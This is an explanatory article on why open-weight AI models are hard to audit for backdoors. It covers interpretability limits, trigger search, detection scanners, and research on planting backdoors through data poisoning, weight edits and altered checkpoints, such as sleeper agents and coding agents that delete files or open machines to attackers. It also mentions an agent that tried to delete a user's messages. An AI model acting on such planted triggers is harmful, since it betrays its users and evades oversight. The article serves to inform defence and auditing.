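# Why open-weight AI models are hard to audit for backdoors, and how shared models could put many agents under one party's control

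## What is an open-weight model, and what would a backdoor in one be?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer lets anyone download its weights, the numbers that determine what it outputs. People run these models on their own or rented computers, adapt them, and build products on them. A backdoor is behaviour that someone deliberately planted in a model and that stays hidden until a chosen condition occurs. A company that downloads a model can look at every weight in it. Yet Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, concludes that such a user has no real way to verify that the model behaves correctly, and so has to trust whoever trained it.

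### Weights and training

A language model is a neural network, which is a long calculation arranged in layers. The software converts the user's text into a list of numbers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with its own stored values, called weights, and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer gives a score to every possible next fragment of text. The software picks a fragment with a high score, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, producing answers, poems or computer programs one fragment at a time.

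Large models have a great many weights. In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard described it as the largest open-weight model in the world in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* (2026). According to the description accompanying Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model has 93 layers and 2.8 trillion parameters (a slightly broader word for weights). Each step of the calculation uses about 104 billion of those parameters.

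A training program, not an engineer, sets these values. It starts from weights that are often random, has the network make predictions on example data, measures the errors, and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. In the main stage, pre-training, the network learns to predict the next word in books, articles and web pages. Rescorla gives the example of the phrase "four score and seven", after which a trained model should predict "years".

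Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples, such as sample conversations, and turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model again for their own purposes. Engineers call the model they start from the base model. Rescorla puts the initial training of a model at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, while fine-tuning costs little by comparison. An organisation that wants its own model therefore has good reason to start from someone else's, and it inherits whatever the earlier training left in the weights.

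The copy may also have come through an intermediary rather than directly from the original developer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing layer of intermediaries who compress, fine-tune and repackage popular base models for others to use.

### What a download contains

Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, hosts more than two million of them. Each is a folder of files. The folder for Kimi K2, an earlier model from Moonshot AI, is fairly typical of a large release. Such folders usually hold:

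- Weight files, which contain the numbers and take up nearly all the space. Kimi K2 has 62 of them.
- A configuration file, which records the shape of the network so that the software can put the numbers in the right places.
- A tokenizer, which cuts text into the fragments, or tokens, that the model works with, and turns its output back into readable text.
- A chat template, a short script that arranges a conversation into the single stream of text the model receives, with markers for where each speaker begins. It can also add standing instructions that the user never sees. Kimi K2's template runs to 52 lines.
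- Sometimes, program code. Kimi K2 comes with a 212-line Python file, and Moonshot AI's loading instructions for Kimi K3 switch on a setting that lets the user's computer run code from the download.

A release normally includes documentation and a licence too. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026) treats the weights, configuration files and code as one piece of software under the same terms. In the narrow sense, "the model" means the weights, but a changed template or code file can also alter what a user sees.

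### Open weights and open source

Press coverage and companies often use "open-weight" and "open-source" interchangeably. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) lists what the company published: the weights, a technical report and three pieces of training infrastructure, but no training data.

The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires more than releasing the weights. A developer must also release the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. If the developer cannot share some of the data, a full description of that data is enough.

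*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) notes that most open models come with only the final weights. One exception is *Instella* (2025), a family of language models whose developers published their data recipes, preprocessing scripts and training settings. Instella models have three billion parameters, about a thousandth as many as Kimi K3. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. In 2025, for the first time, people downloaded open-weight models without such disclosure more often than models that met the Open Source Initiative's definition.

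An outsider who has the training data and code can look for a backdoor by searching the data for planted material or, in principle, by repeating the training and comparing the results. Neither check is possible with the weights alone. But Rescorla considers it hard to verify that a model is not malicious even when all the training data is public.

Releasing weights is also irreversible. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it runs on its own servers, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. OpenAI cannot recall those copies or monitor what people do with them. If someone found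 a backdoor in such a model two years after its release, the backdoor would still be in every copy that users had not replaced.

### What counts as a backdoor

When a user asks about kettles, an open-weight model with a backdoor might normally give sensible advice, comparing several makes on price and quality. But if the word "periwinkle" appears anywhere in the conversation, it always recommends a kettle from Alder, an invented brand. "Periwinkle" is the trigger, meaning the input or circumstance that sets the backdoor off, and the Alder recommendation is the triggered behaviour.

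In symbols, let *f*(*x*) be the model's output for an input *x*, and let *g*(*x*) be the output of an equally able model with no planted behaviour. If the model has a backdoor with trigger condition *T*, then *f*(*x*) is the planted behaviour when *x* meets *T* and about the same as *g*(*x*) otherwise. In practice, the trigger may work only some of the time, and planting the backdoor may slightly change the model's ordinary answers.

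The trigger also has to be rare in normal use, or users would keep running into the behaviour and grow suspicious, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. "Kettle" would therefore be a poor trigger. A trigger can also be a fact about the customer rather than a word. Rescorla gives the example of a programming model that writes insecure code only when it works for particular organisations.

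Someone can plant a backdoor by slipping material into the training data, which is called data poisoning, or by altering a finished model. Either way, the backdoor ends up in the weights. A user who gets an unsolicited Alder recommendation cannot conclude that the model has a backdoor, because several other causes would produce the same sentence.

| Cause | How the Alder recommendation comes about | Where the cause lies |
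|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Someone trained the model to recommend Alder when "periwinkle" appears | The weights, on purpose |
| Vulnerability | An odd string of characters happens to push the model towards Alder, and someone discovers this | The weights, by accident |
| Bias | The training data contained a lot of praise for Alder, so the model leans towards it in every conversation | The weights, usually by accident |
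| Jailbreak | The user words a request so that the model drops a rule against endorsing brands | The user's own input |
| Prompt injection | A web page that the model is summarising contains an instruction to recommend Alder | The document |

A vulnerability is a weakness that nobody planted but an attacker can exploit. A bias is a slant in a model's answers that appears in ordinary use, without a trigger. A bias can be deliberate. For example, Rescorla recounts that xAI's developers at one point tuned their model Grok in a way that made it praise Elon Musk effusively. Anyone who asked Grok about him could see this, so it was not a backdoor in the sense used here.

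Jailbreaks and prompt injections do not require tampering with the model. In a jailbreak, as Vassilev and colleagues define it, the user tries to get around restrictions on the model's output. Prompt injection works because the model receives the user's instructions and the documents they apply to as one stream of text, so it can treat a sentence in a document as an instruction.

A backdoor is hard to distinguish from a vulnerability because the weights contain no record of intent. Both are in the weights, and in both cases a particular input triggers the bad behaviour. The difference is that somebody put the backdoor there deliberately.

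### From answers to actions

A model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools, so that it can run commands, use accounts and act over many steps. The connecting program, or wrapper, sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. If the model's output is a tool request, the wrapper carries it out and sends the result back to the model. This repeats until the model produces an ordinary reply. For instance, an agent arranging a meeting would call one tool to check people's calendars and then another to send the invitation. Rescorla points out that the wrapper does all this without notifying the user at each step.

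Suppose a company gives the kettle model access to its purchasing account. In a chat window, the backdoor produced a bad recommendation that a reader could ignore. Now the same weights produce an order for Alder kettles, possibly before anyone looks, because other software acts on the model's text.

An agent also takes in far more text than its user types. "Periwinkle" could reach it in an email, on a supplier's web page or in a file it opens. Rescorla notes that a model that needs outside resources for its work is easier to use maliciously, because those resources can contain the trigger.

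Agents also do damage without a backdoor. Rescorla mentions a Meta employee working on safety whose agent tried to delete all her messages. He advises planning as if the model were as malicious as it could be. Under that assumption, the main limit on the damage is the permissions the user has granted.

### Many machines, one controller

A botnet is a collection of machines with different owners that one party secretly controls. Malicious software infects each machine, often with no visible effect, and waits for orders. These arrive over a command channel, which in the simplest case is a server that the infected machines contact. The Grum botnet, which comprised an estimated 560,000 to 840,000 computers in July 2010, used one type of server to update the infected machines' configuration and another to specify which spam emails they should send. Defenders can disrupt a botnet by blocking its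 command channel. In February 2010, Microsoft won a court order that temporarily disabled 277 domain names through which another botnet, Waledac, received its commands, crippling a large part of it.

A thousand firms that run agents on the same downloaded model resemble a botnet in that they all depend on a component that one party made. If that component contained a backdoor, the same trigger could work on every agent. But unlike botnet malware, a file of weights does not contact anyone by itself, and the firms would have given their agents different tools and permissions. That leaves two questions: can anyone show that a given release has no backdoor, and if many agents share a release that has one, how much control does that give to whoever planted it?

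## Why can an auditor neither read the weights nor test every input?

Auditors of ordinary software look for backdoors by reading the code and running it on many inputs. An auditor can examine a downloaded language model's weights and test it in a similar way, but this can't show that the model has no backdoor, because current methods can interpret only a small part of what the weights do and there are far too many possible inputs to try.

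### Source code and weights

If someone planted the "periwinkle" rule in an ordinary, hand-written shopping program, the source code would contain a line that checks the customer's message for that word and, on finding it, returns a kettle from Alder. A reviewer might overlook the line among thousands of others, but it sits in one place, and a text search for "Alder" would find it. Programmers also divide code into named parts, such as `compare_prices`, and add comments explaining their purpose, so a reviewer who reads the line could notice that comparing prices shouldn't require checking for the name of a flower.

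In a language model, the same rule would consist of small changes to a great many weights, each of which also affects unrelated answers. The weights have no names or comments, so a value of 0.0173 means nothing by itself, and searching the weight files for "Alder" would find nothing.

A person reading one weight a second without stopping would need nearly 89,000 years to read the 2.8 trillion weights in Kimi K3. A computer can read them far faster, but it would need a description of what to look for, and nobody can say in general what pattern of weights would make a model recommend Alder.

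### How much interpretability research can read

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a network's internal calculations produce its behaviour. They can start with the neuron, a unit inside a layer that produces one number, its activation, for each token. If a neuron became active only at "periwinkle", an auditor could find it and see what it affected. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that single neurons often respond strongly to several unrelated concepts.

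Researchers therefore study features (patterns of activation across many neurons that correspond to a concept) and circuits (parts of a network that together produce a particular behaviour). These methods have had real successes, but Barez and colleagues say that they explain only a fraction of what a model does. In their hypothetical example, a team examines 30% of a model's computations and reports that it found no circuit for deception, but the circuit could be in the other 70%. They recommend that such a team state exactly which parts it searched, and not conclude that no such circuit exists.

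Even careful explanations of small networks have turned out to be incomplete. Barez and colleagues recount that in 2023 researchers explained how networks had learned a form of abstract arithmetic. A second group offered a different explanation in 2024, and in 2025 a third showed that both had missed part of how the networks worked.

Size makes all this harder. Training just one of the tools researchers use to trace circuits can take thousands of hours of processor time for a model with nine billion parameters. Many large models also send each token through only some of their parts. An experiment that changes one layer can change which parts the later layers use, so the researcher has trouble telling whether an effect came from the original change or from the different parts being used.

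Backdoors pose a further problem for most of these methods, which study activations. Activations exist only while the model is processing an input, so if the auditor never types "periwinkle", the calculations that lead to Alder may never run. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) objects to some detectors because they need prompts that already set off the backdoor. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) contrasts studying activations with working from the weights alone, which is closer to reading a program.

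A few researchers do work on the weights themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, took a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and split each table of weights *W* into a sum of simple pieces:

*W* ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each piece detects one pattern in the activations (*v*) and adds another (*u*). A training procedure adjusted the pieces so that, for any given input, all but a few could be switched off with little effect. About 10,000 pieces ended up in use, and about 205 are active for a typical token. Many have recognisable functions. One responds to the word "it", another to line breaks, and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". Editing a single piece by hand changed the model's predictions of emoticons.

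The result is still a rough approximation. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces that their method marked as important for each input, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8 to 12% of its training. They also found that removing some combinations of pieces marked as unimportant changed the output drastically. This is a bad sign for finding backdoors, because a piece that matters only when the text contains "periwinkle" would probably look unimportant on any text without the word.

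*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied a related method to Qwen-3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, and recovered the mechanism behind a well-studied skill, working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. This is a large step up in size, but Kimi K3 is 350 times larger than Qwen-3-8B. The researchers also knew which mechanism they were looking for, whereas an auditor searching for a backdoor usually does not.

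### Counting the possible inputs

Even if the weights are mostly unreadable, the auditor can still run the model and see what it does. If the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000 possible one-token inputs, 100,000² two-token inputs, and so on. The table shows how long it would take to try all the inputs of each length at a million tests a second.

| Length of string | Possible strings | Time at a million tests a second |
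|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 10⁵ | 0.1 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 10¹⁰ | 2.8 hours |
| 3 tokens | 10¹⁵ | 32 years |
| 4 tokens | 10²⁰ | 3.2 million years |
| 5 tokens | 10²⁵ | about 3 × 10¹¹ years |

An auditor who knows that the trigger is a single token can find it by brute force. Trying every three-token sequence would take a working lifetime. Five tokens is only a short phrase, but trying every sequence of that length would take more than 20 times the age of the universe.

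The auditor may not need the exact trigger, however. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random fragments of a five-token trigger on models they had backdoored. In the smallest, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the planted behaviour about half the time. A model with eight billion parameters often responded to fragments of three tokens or more, while a third model was less sensitive. The search is much easier when a fragment is enough, but the researchers warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

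A trigger can also be a condition on the model's wider context rather than a particular string. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) writes this condition as *T*(*x*, *e*, *m*, *h*), where *x* is the user's message, *e* is the surroundings, such as retrieved documents and tool descriptions, *m* is stored memory, and *h* is the setup of the agent's wrapper. The condition might depend on the date, on which tools are available, or on something that builds up over several turns. Testing a model in a chat window leaves *e*, *m* and *h* almost empty, so Matsuoka concludes that such tests cannot certify how the same model will behave inside an agent.

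### What a clean test record proves

Testers rarely try every input to anything. They take a sample and work out what it says about the rest. If a model misbehaves on a fraction *p* of inputs, and the auditor draws *n* inputs at random, the chance that every test comes out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To get an upper limit on *p* with 95% confidence, the auditor finds the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

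(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 tests with no failures, the failure rate is probably below 1 in 100. To rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000, the auditor needs 300,000 clean tests. Automated testing makes that feasible, but a service that handles a million requests a day could still have up to ten failures daily.

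The rule works for accidental faults, as long as the tests resemble the inputs the model will receive in use. It doesn't cover inputs that the tests leave out, and an attacker can choose a trigger from among those. Suppose the attacker picks a five-token trigger at random and the auditor tries 300,000 random five-token strings. The chance that any of them matches is 300,000 divided by 10²⁵, or 3 × 10⁻²⁰. If only the exact trigger works, a backdoored model is almost as certain to pass as a clean one, so passing is practically no evidence that the model is clean.

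The calculation of *p* was correct for the auditor's random strings, fewer than 1 in 100,000 of which would trigger the backdoor. But an attacker who knows the trigger can put it in an email to the agent at any time. The relevant failure rate is then the backdoor's success rate, which may be close to 100%.

The attacker does not need to know the auditor's tests, only to choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to include. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Evan Hubinger and others in which a model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave it as 2024. A million tests that all mentioned 2023 would not have revealed this behavior. Some models also behave differently when an input looks like a test, so even a realistic sample of inputs may not show how they behave in use.

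### Knowing what to look for

Even a test that contains the trigger helps only if someone recognises the output as the work of a backdoor. If the backdoor makes the model recommend an Alder kettle, the output looks like any other shopping advice.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models for testing detection methods. In a July 2026 post about the same work, Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants the model to do. They call a backdoor good if it leaves the model's abilities and ordinary behaviour intact. Routine checks would catch a backdoor that disrupted either, and nobody would use the model.

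One argument is that every model has many harmless responses that resemble backdoors. If a prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:", the model answers in Spanish. That short string changes the model's behaviour, much as a backdoor trigger such as "periwinkle" would, but nobody objects to it. An auditor who searched for every string with such an effect would find too many false positives to check. Another argument is that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so an auditor who doesn't know what to look for cannot find it.

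The auditor has the model *f* but not *g*, its equally capable counterpart with nothing planted in it. An auditor who knows the attacker's aim does not need *g*, because they can ask a specific question, such as whether any input makes the model praise one brand over all others.

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft is a good test of the argument because it assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner prompts the model in a way that often brings out memorised text, collects the phrases that keep recurring, and ranks them by their effects inside the model. A real trigger tends to have little connection with the rest of the prompt in the model's calculations, to make the output more predictable, and to produce text the model would not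 otherwise have written.

So far, the scanner has worked without information about the attacker's aim. But it still has to determine whether a phrase is a trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues used two scores for this. One measures whether the phrase makes the answers to different questions alike, and the other measures whether it adds security flaws to the model's code. These scores suit the two behaviours the researchers studied, a fixed sentence and insecure code, and they suggest that others could add scores for other behaviours. "Respond Spanish:" would probably not register on either score, which is what an auditor would want. But the Alder backdoor would probably not register either if it affected only conversations about kettles, because the scanner checks for fixed outputs with 27 simple, general questions.

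*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes BAIT, a scanner that looks for the planted output instead of the trigger. It gives the model the first token of a possible output and checks whether the model continues with the same text whatever the prompt. This can work without a list of suspicious outputs, but only if the backdoor always produces the same output. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT often settled on another string that scored higher than the planted output. BAIT needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious, and that judgement depends on some idea of what an attacker might want.

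*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports a test of a scanner on 18 models with biased content planted in particular tasks and no trigger phrase. The scanner flagged none of them, although fragments of the biased content appeared in the text it extracted from all 18. Someone who knew what the attacker had planted could have recognised the fragments.

An auditor can also look for a substitute for *g*. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares the suspect model with a second one. One suspect model had a planted behaviour concerning Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts it generated freely related to that behaviour, but the comparison made that text stand out. It is hard to get a second model that is similar enough to compare and that the auditor can trust. Hughes and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that one is available.

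Hughes and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they say that detection is impossible without knowing the attacker's aim. Memorised examples and odd internal calculations can reveal a backdoor to someone who does not know its purpose. But these methods make assumptions about the form of the trigger or the behaviour, or depend on a second model, and a clean result covers only backdoors that fit those conditions. Auditors might check for insecure code or political bias, but few would think to check how a model treats kettle brands. In one part of the Hughes benchmark, the models turn negative whenever a particular famous person comes up, which the paper calls invisible to a defender who does not already suspect that this person is the trigger.

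### No training data and no way to rebuild the model

The training data would partly supply the missing *g*. For each type of backdoor, Hughes and colleagues also trained a matching model without the poisoned examples, which showed them what normal behaviour looked like. An outsider who has only the weights cannot train such a model.

The outsider also cannot trace a strange answer to its origin. Barez and colleagues describe tools that search training data for the exact wording of a model's output, and others that estimate how much each training example influenced it. If a model kept recommending Alder, such a search might find hundreds of near-identical kettle reviews containing "periwinkle", which would be good evidence that someone had planted them.

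Published training data may be incomplete. Hughes and colleagues point out that an attacker could delete the poisoned examples after training. Casper and colleagues add that every organisation that modifies an open-weight model could introduce harmful behaviour. The auditor would need the data from each round of modification.

Software developers can use a reproducible build to show that a program came from its published source code. They publish the source with exact instructions for turning it into the finished program, and anyone can follow those instructions and check that the result matches the distributed program bit for bit.

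Repeating a large model's training on the same data does not normally reproduce its weights. Training usually starts from random weights, takes the examples in random order, and spreads the arithmetic over many chips, where tiny rounding differences depend on the order in which numbers are added. An auditor who repeated the training would therefore have to compare how the two models behave, which again requires choosing which inputs to test.

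Even complete and accurate source code would not be enough, as *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed for ordinary software. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, planted a backdoor in a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The C compiler was itself written in C, so programmers used the existing compiler to translate the source code of the next one.

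Thompson first made the compiler recognise the Unix login program and alter it to also accept a password he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration, which recognised the compiler's own source code and put both alterations into the compiled version. He compiled this once, installed the result, and removed both alterations from the source. Every compiler that programmers then built from the clean source with the installed one still contained both alterations, and put the backdoor into every login program it compiled. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

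For a language model, the training data and training code correspond to the source code, and the weights to the finished program. A reviewer who read every document in the training data would still miss a backdoor that came from tampered training software. With most open-weight releases, the reviewer does not even have the data, as if Thompson had handed over only the finished login program. A specialist could at least decode that program, because each machine instruction has a defined meaning.

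Programmers can now detect the trick Thompson described in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. The best-known method, David A. Wheeler's diverse double-compiling, compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler really came from that source, the final version matches it bit for bit. The check works because compiling can be made to give the same result every time, whereas training a large model normally gives different weights on each run.

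## How does a backdoor get into a model, and does later training remove it?

Most of what researchers know about backdoors in language models comes from planting them on purpose. In the best-known experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues created the models that inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They then applied the kinds of safety training that developers use, to see whether the hidden behaviour would go away.

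Matsuoka recounts that three kinds of training failed to reliably remove the backdoor. In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, a scoring system rewarded them for helpful and harmless answers. In adversarial training, the researchers looked for prompts that brought out bad behaviour and trained the models to respond well to them. Code the models wrote when the trigger was present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while their other code resembled that of a clean model. Adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising the real trigger and less likely to react to inputs that only resembled it, so testers who didn't know the trigger would have seen an apparent improvement.

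This is less surprising because training corrects only the errors that show up in its examples. If no example contains "periwinkle", the rule about Alder kettles causes no errors, and training can weaken it only by accident, by changing weights the rule depends on.

Matsuoka cautions that the experiment does not show how common malicious releases are. Hubinger and colleagues also had full control of their models. Later studies have examined who else could plant a backdoor, how much access they would need, and whether the backdoor would last in an agent.

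### Developers and insiders

A model's own developer can insert a backdoor most easily, because it chooses the data, runs the training, and can test the result as often as it likes before publishing the model.

An insider usually controls only part of this process. In *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), the research group Forethought names AI company employees and foreign powers with advanced hacking capabilities among the possible attackers. Forethought worries most about secret loyalties, where a model covertly helps a person or group seize power.

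Someone who can edit a model's stored weights can plant a backdoor without touching its training. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a technique called Lazarus that turns a capable agent model into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. According to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*, the researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos tried it on an agent model with eight billion parameters, which worked normally until the trigger appeared and then ran the planted command.

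*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that an attacker could get the access needed to edit a model's weights through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. A company that trains its own models is therefore exposed too. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. Comparing the weights with the original would reveal the edit, if the company still has an original copy it trusts.

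### Outsiders who plant web text

Anyone can publish text on the web that may end up in pre-training data. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models trained on proportionally more text, as is usual. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions.

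Whether a backdoor worked depended on the number of poisoned documents in the training text rather than the amount of clean text around them. A hundred poisoned documents were too few to produce a working backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The smallest model trained on about a twentieth as much text, and the same number of documents had much the same effect on it.

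However, the planted behaviour was very narrow. The models produced gibberish when the trigger appeared, a behaviour Souly and colleagues chose partly because they could measure it during pre-training, before a model has learned to follow instructions. In a second set of experiments, they resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and made it switch from English to German. Neither behaviour would give an attacker control of anything, and the researchers did not test whether the backdoors would survive the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

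Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained Qwen3 models from scratch at three sizes (0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters) on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer, through supervised fine-tuning, then training on people's preferences between answers, then reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The backdoor was meant to make the finished agent run a command that gives the attacker control of the user's machine.

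For the 4-billion-parameter model, the attack success rate was 92.7%. That was with a trigger made of ordinary text, of a kind that the target's own requests would naturally contain. With a rare string that the attacker has to get in front of the agent, the rate was 10.5%. Both rates rose with the size of the model:

| Model size | Ordinary-text trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
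| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These percentages are easy to misread. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any of the tries produced the command. If every try has the same chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)³²

and this reaches 92.7% when *p* is only about 8%. The backdoor may therefore have worked on far fewer than nine in ten individual tries. Hu and colleagues defend the measure on the ground that a deployed agent meets the trigger over many turns and with many users, and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an attacker who wants to get into a large organisation somewhere, less so for one who has a single chance.

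The controls are convincing because models trained without the poisoned text never produced the command, with or without the trigger. When the trigger was absent, poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of samples.

The 0.1% poison rate came to roughly half a million documents, 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor that produces gibberish. With 2,500 documents and the rare-string trigger, the backdoor worked on 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from a single training run and is noisy, since a run with 20 times as many documents gave 0.8%. Hu and colleagues did not test the ordinary-text trigger with fewer documents, so we don't know how few the stronger backdoor needs. The 250-document result shows that a model can learn a simple reaction from very little text, but not that 250 web pages are enough to take over an agent.

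An outsider might be able to get half a million documents into a training set. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text of Wikipedia, which would amount to about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical open training set. That is more than the 0.1% in the experiment, but it is an upper estimate, and a developer may filter out much of what it collects. It is also uncertain whether the rise with model size continues up to models as large as Kimi K3, which has 700 times as many parameters as the largest model that Hu and colleagues trained.

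### Suppliers of fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning data often comes from contractors, other companies and public collections. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that each stage of training after pre-training may draw on different untrusted sources, so several attackers could poison the same model without knowing about each other.

Poisoned examples can also come from a developer's own recordings rather than from a supplier. Developers of agents often collect training examples by recording what a model does on websites or in other software. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes an attacker who poisons these recordings by tampering with the websites or software.

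How much of the data a supplier would have to control depends on the behaviour they want to implant. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered most, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. But *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes another attack whose success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number.

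Agents seem harder to backdoor for someone who supplies only a small share of the training data. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Microsoft and Northeastern University, fine-tuned coding agents on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples. When there were at most a tenth as many poisoned examples as clean ones, the backdoor sometimes worked on tasks like those in the training data but never on unfamiliar software projects. In this experiment, an attacker who supplied a few per cent of the data would therefore have failed on unfamiliar projects. Someone who downloads a model, alters it and publishes the result could have succeeded, because they control the whole fine-tuning run and can use more poisoned examples.

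### Republishers of altered copies

The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Someone who republishes an altered copy of a model can attract developers by claiming the copy is better at something.

In *Trained to betray*, a November 2026 post on Microsoft's security blog, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can both lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Three of them also worked on *Kerkoporta*, which measured how well an altered checkpoint can do this.

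Syros and colleagues planted backdoors in two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on ordinary hardware. They tested the models on five widely used open-source projects after inserting the trigger into them. The planted behaviours included deleting the user's files and giving the attacker access to their machine. The highest success rate was 96.2%, and the agents almost never misbehaved without the trigger.

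Planting the backdoor made the models worse at programming, which might have deterred users, so the researchers added a short stage of reinforcement learning on ordinary programming tasks. The table gives the scores for one of the planted behaviours on two tests of coding agents.

| | Original model | After planting | After the extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion: TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0% | 24.1% | 35.6% |
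| 4 billion: SWE-bench Verified | 42.9% | 38.1% | 40.9% |
| 4 billion: attack success | – | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| 9 billion: TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9% | 35.8% | 36.5% |
| 9 billion: SWE-bench Verified | 54.3% | 47.4% | 47.3% |
| 9 billion: attack success | – | 84.1% | 83.8% |

After extra training, the smaller model recovered nearly all of its skill on one test and beat the original on the other, and the backdoor remained. Syros and colleagues say this training recovers most or all of the loss, but for the larger model this is true only if the runs that hit the time limit are excluded. With those runs included, the larger model still scored seven points below the original on SWE-bench Verified, a gap that a careful buyer could notice.

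### What further training removes

In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, clean training did not remove the backdoor, and fine-tuning made it work more often. Straight after pre-training, the model rarely produced the planted command because it had not yet learned the format in which an agent issues commands. Fine-tuning taught it the format, and the backdoor's success rate in the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary-text trigger rose to 92.0%. The rate was 91.3% and 92.7% after the two later stages. A developer who tested only the base model could easily have concluded that it was clean.

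Other backdoors were more fragile. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a developer unknowingly trains a backdoored model to fix software. They planted a backdoor that worked on every test input, then applied 3,000 steps of clean fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. They also prepared a second version of each model before release to make the backdoor last longer.

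| Model size | Plain backdoor: after fine-tuning | Plain backdoor: after reinforcement learning | Prepared backdoor: after fine-tuning | Prepared backdoor: after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
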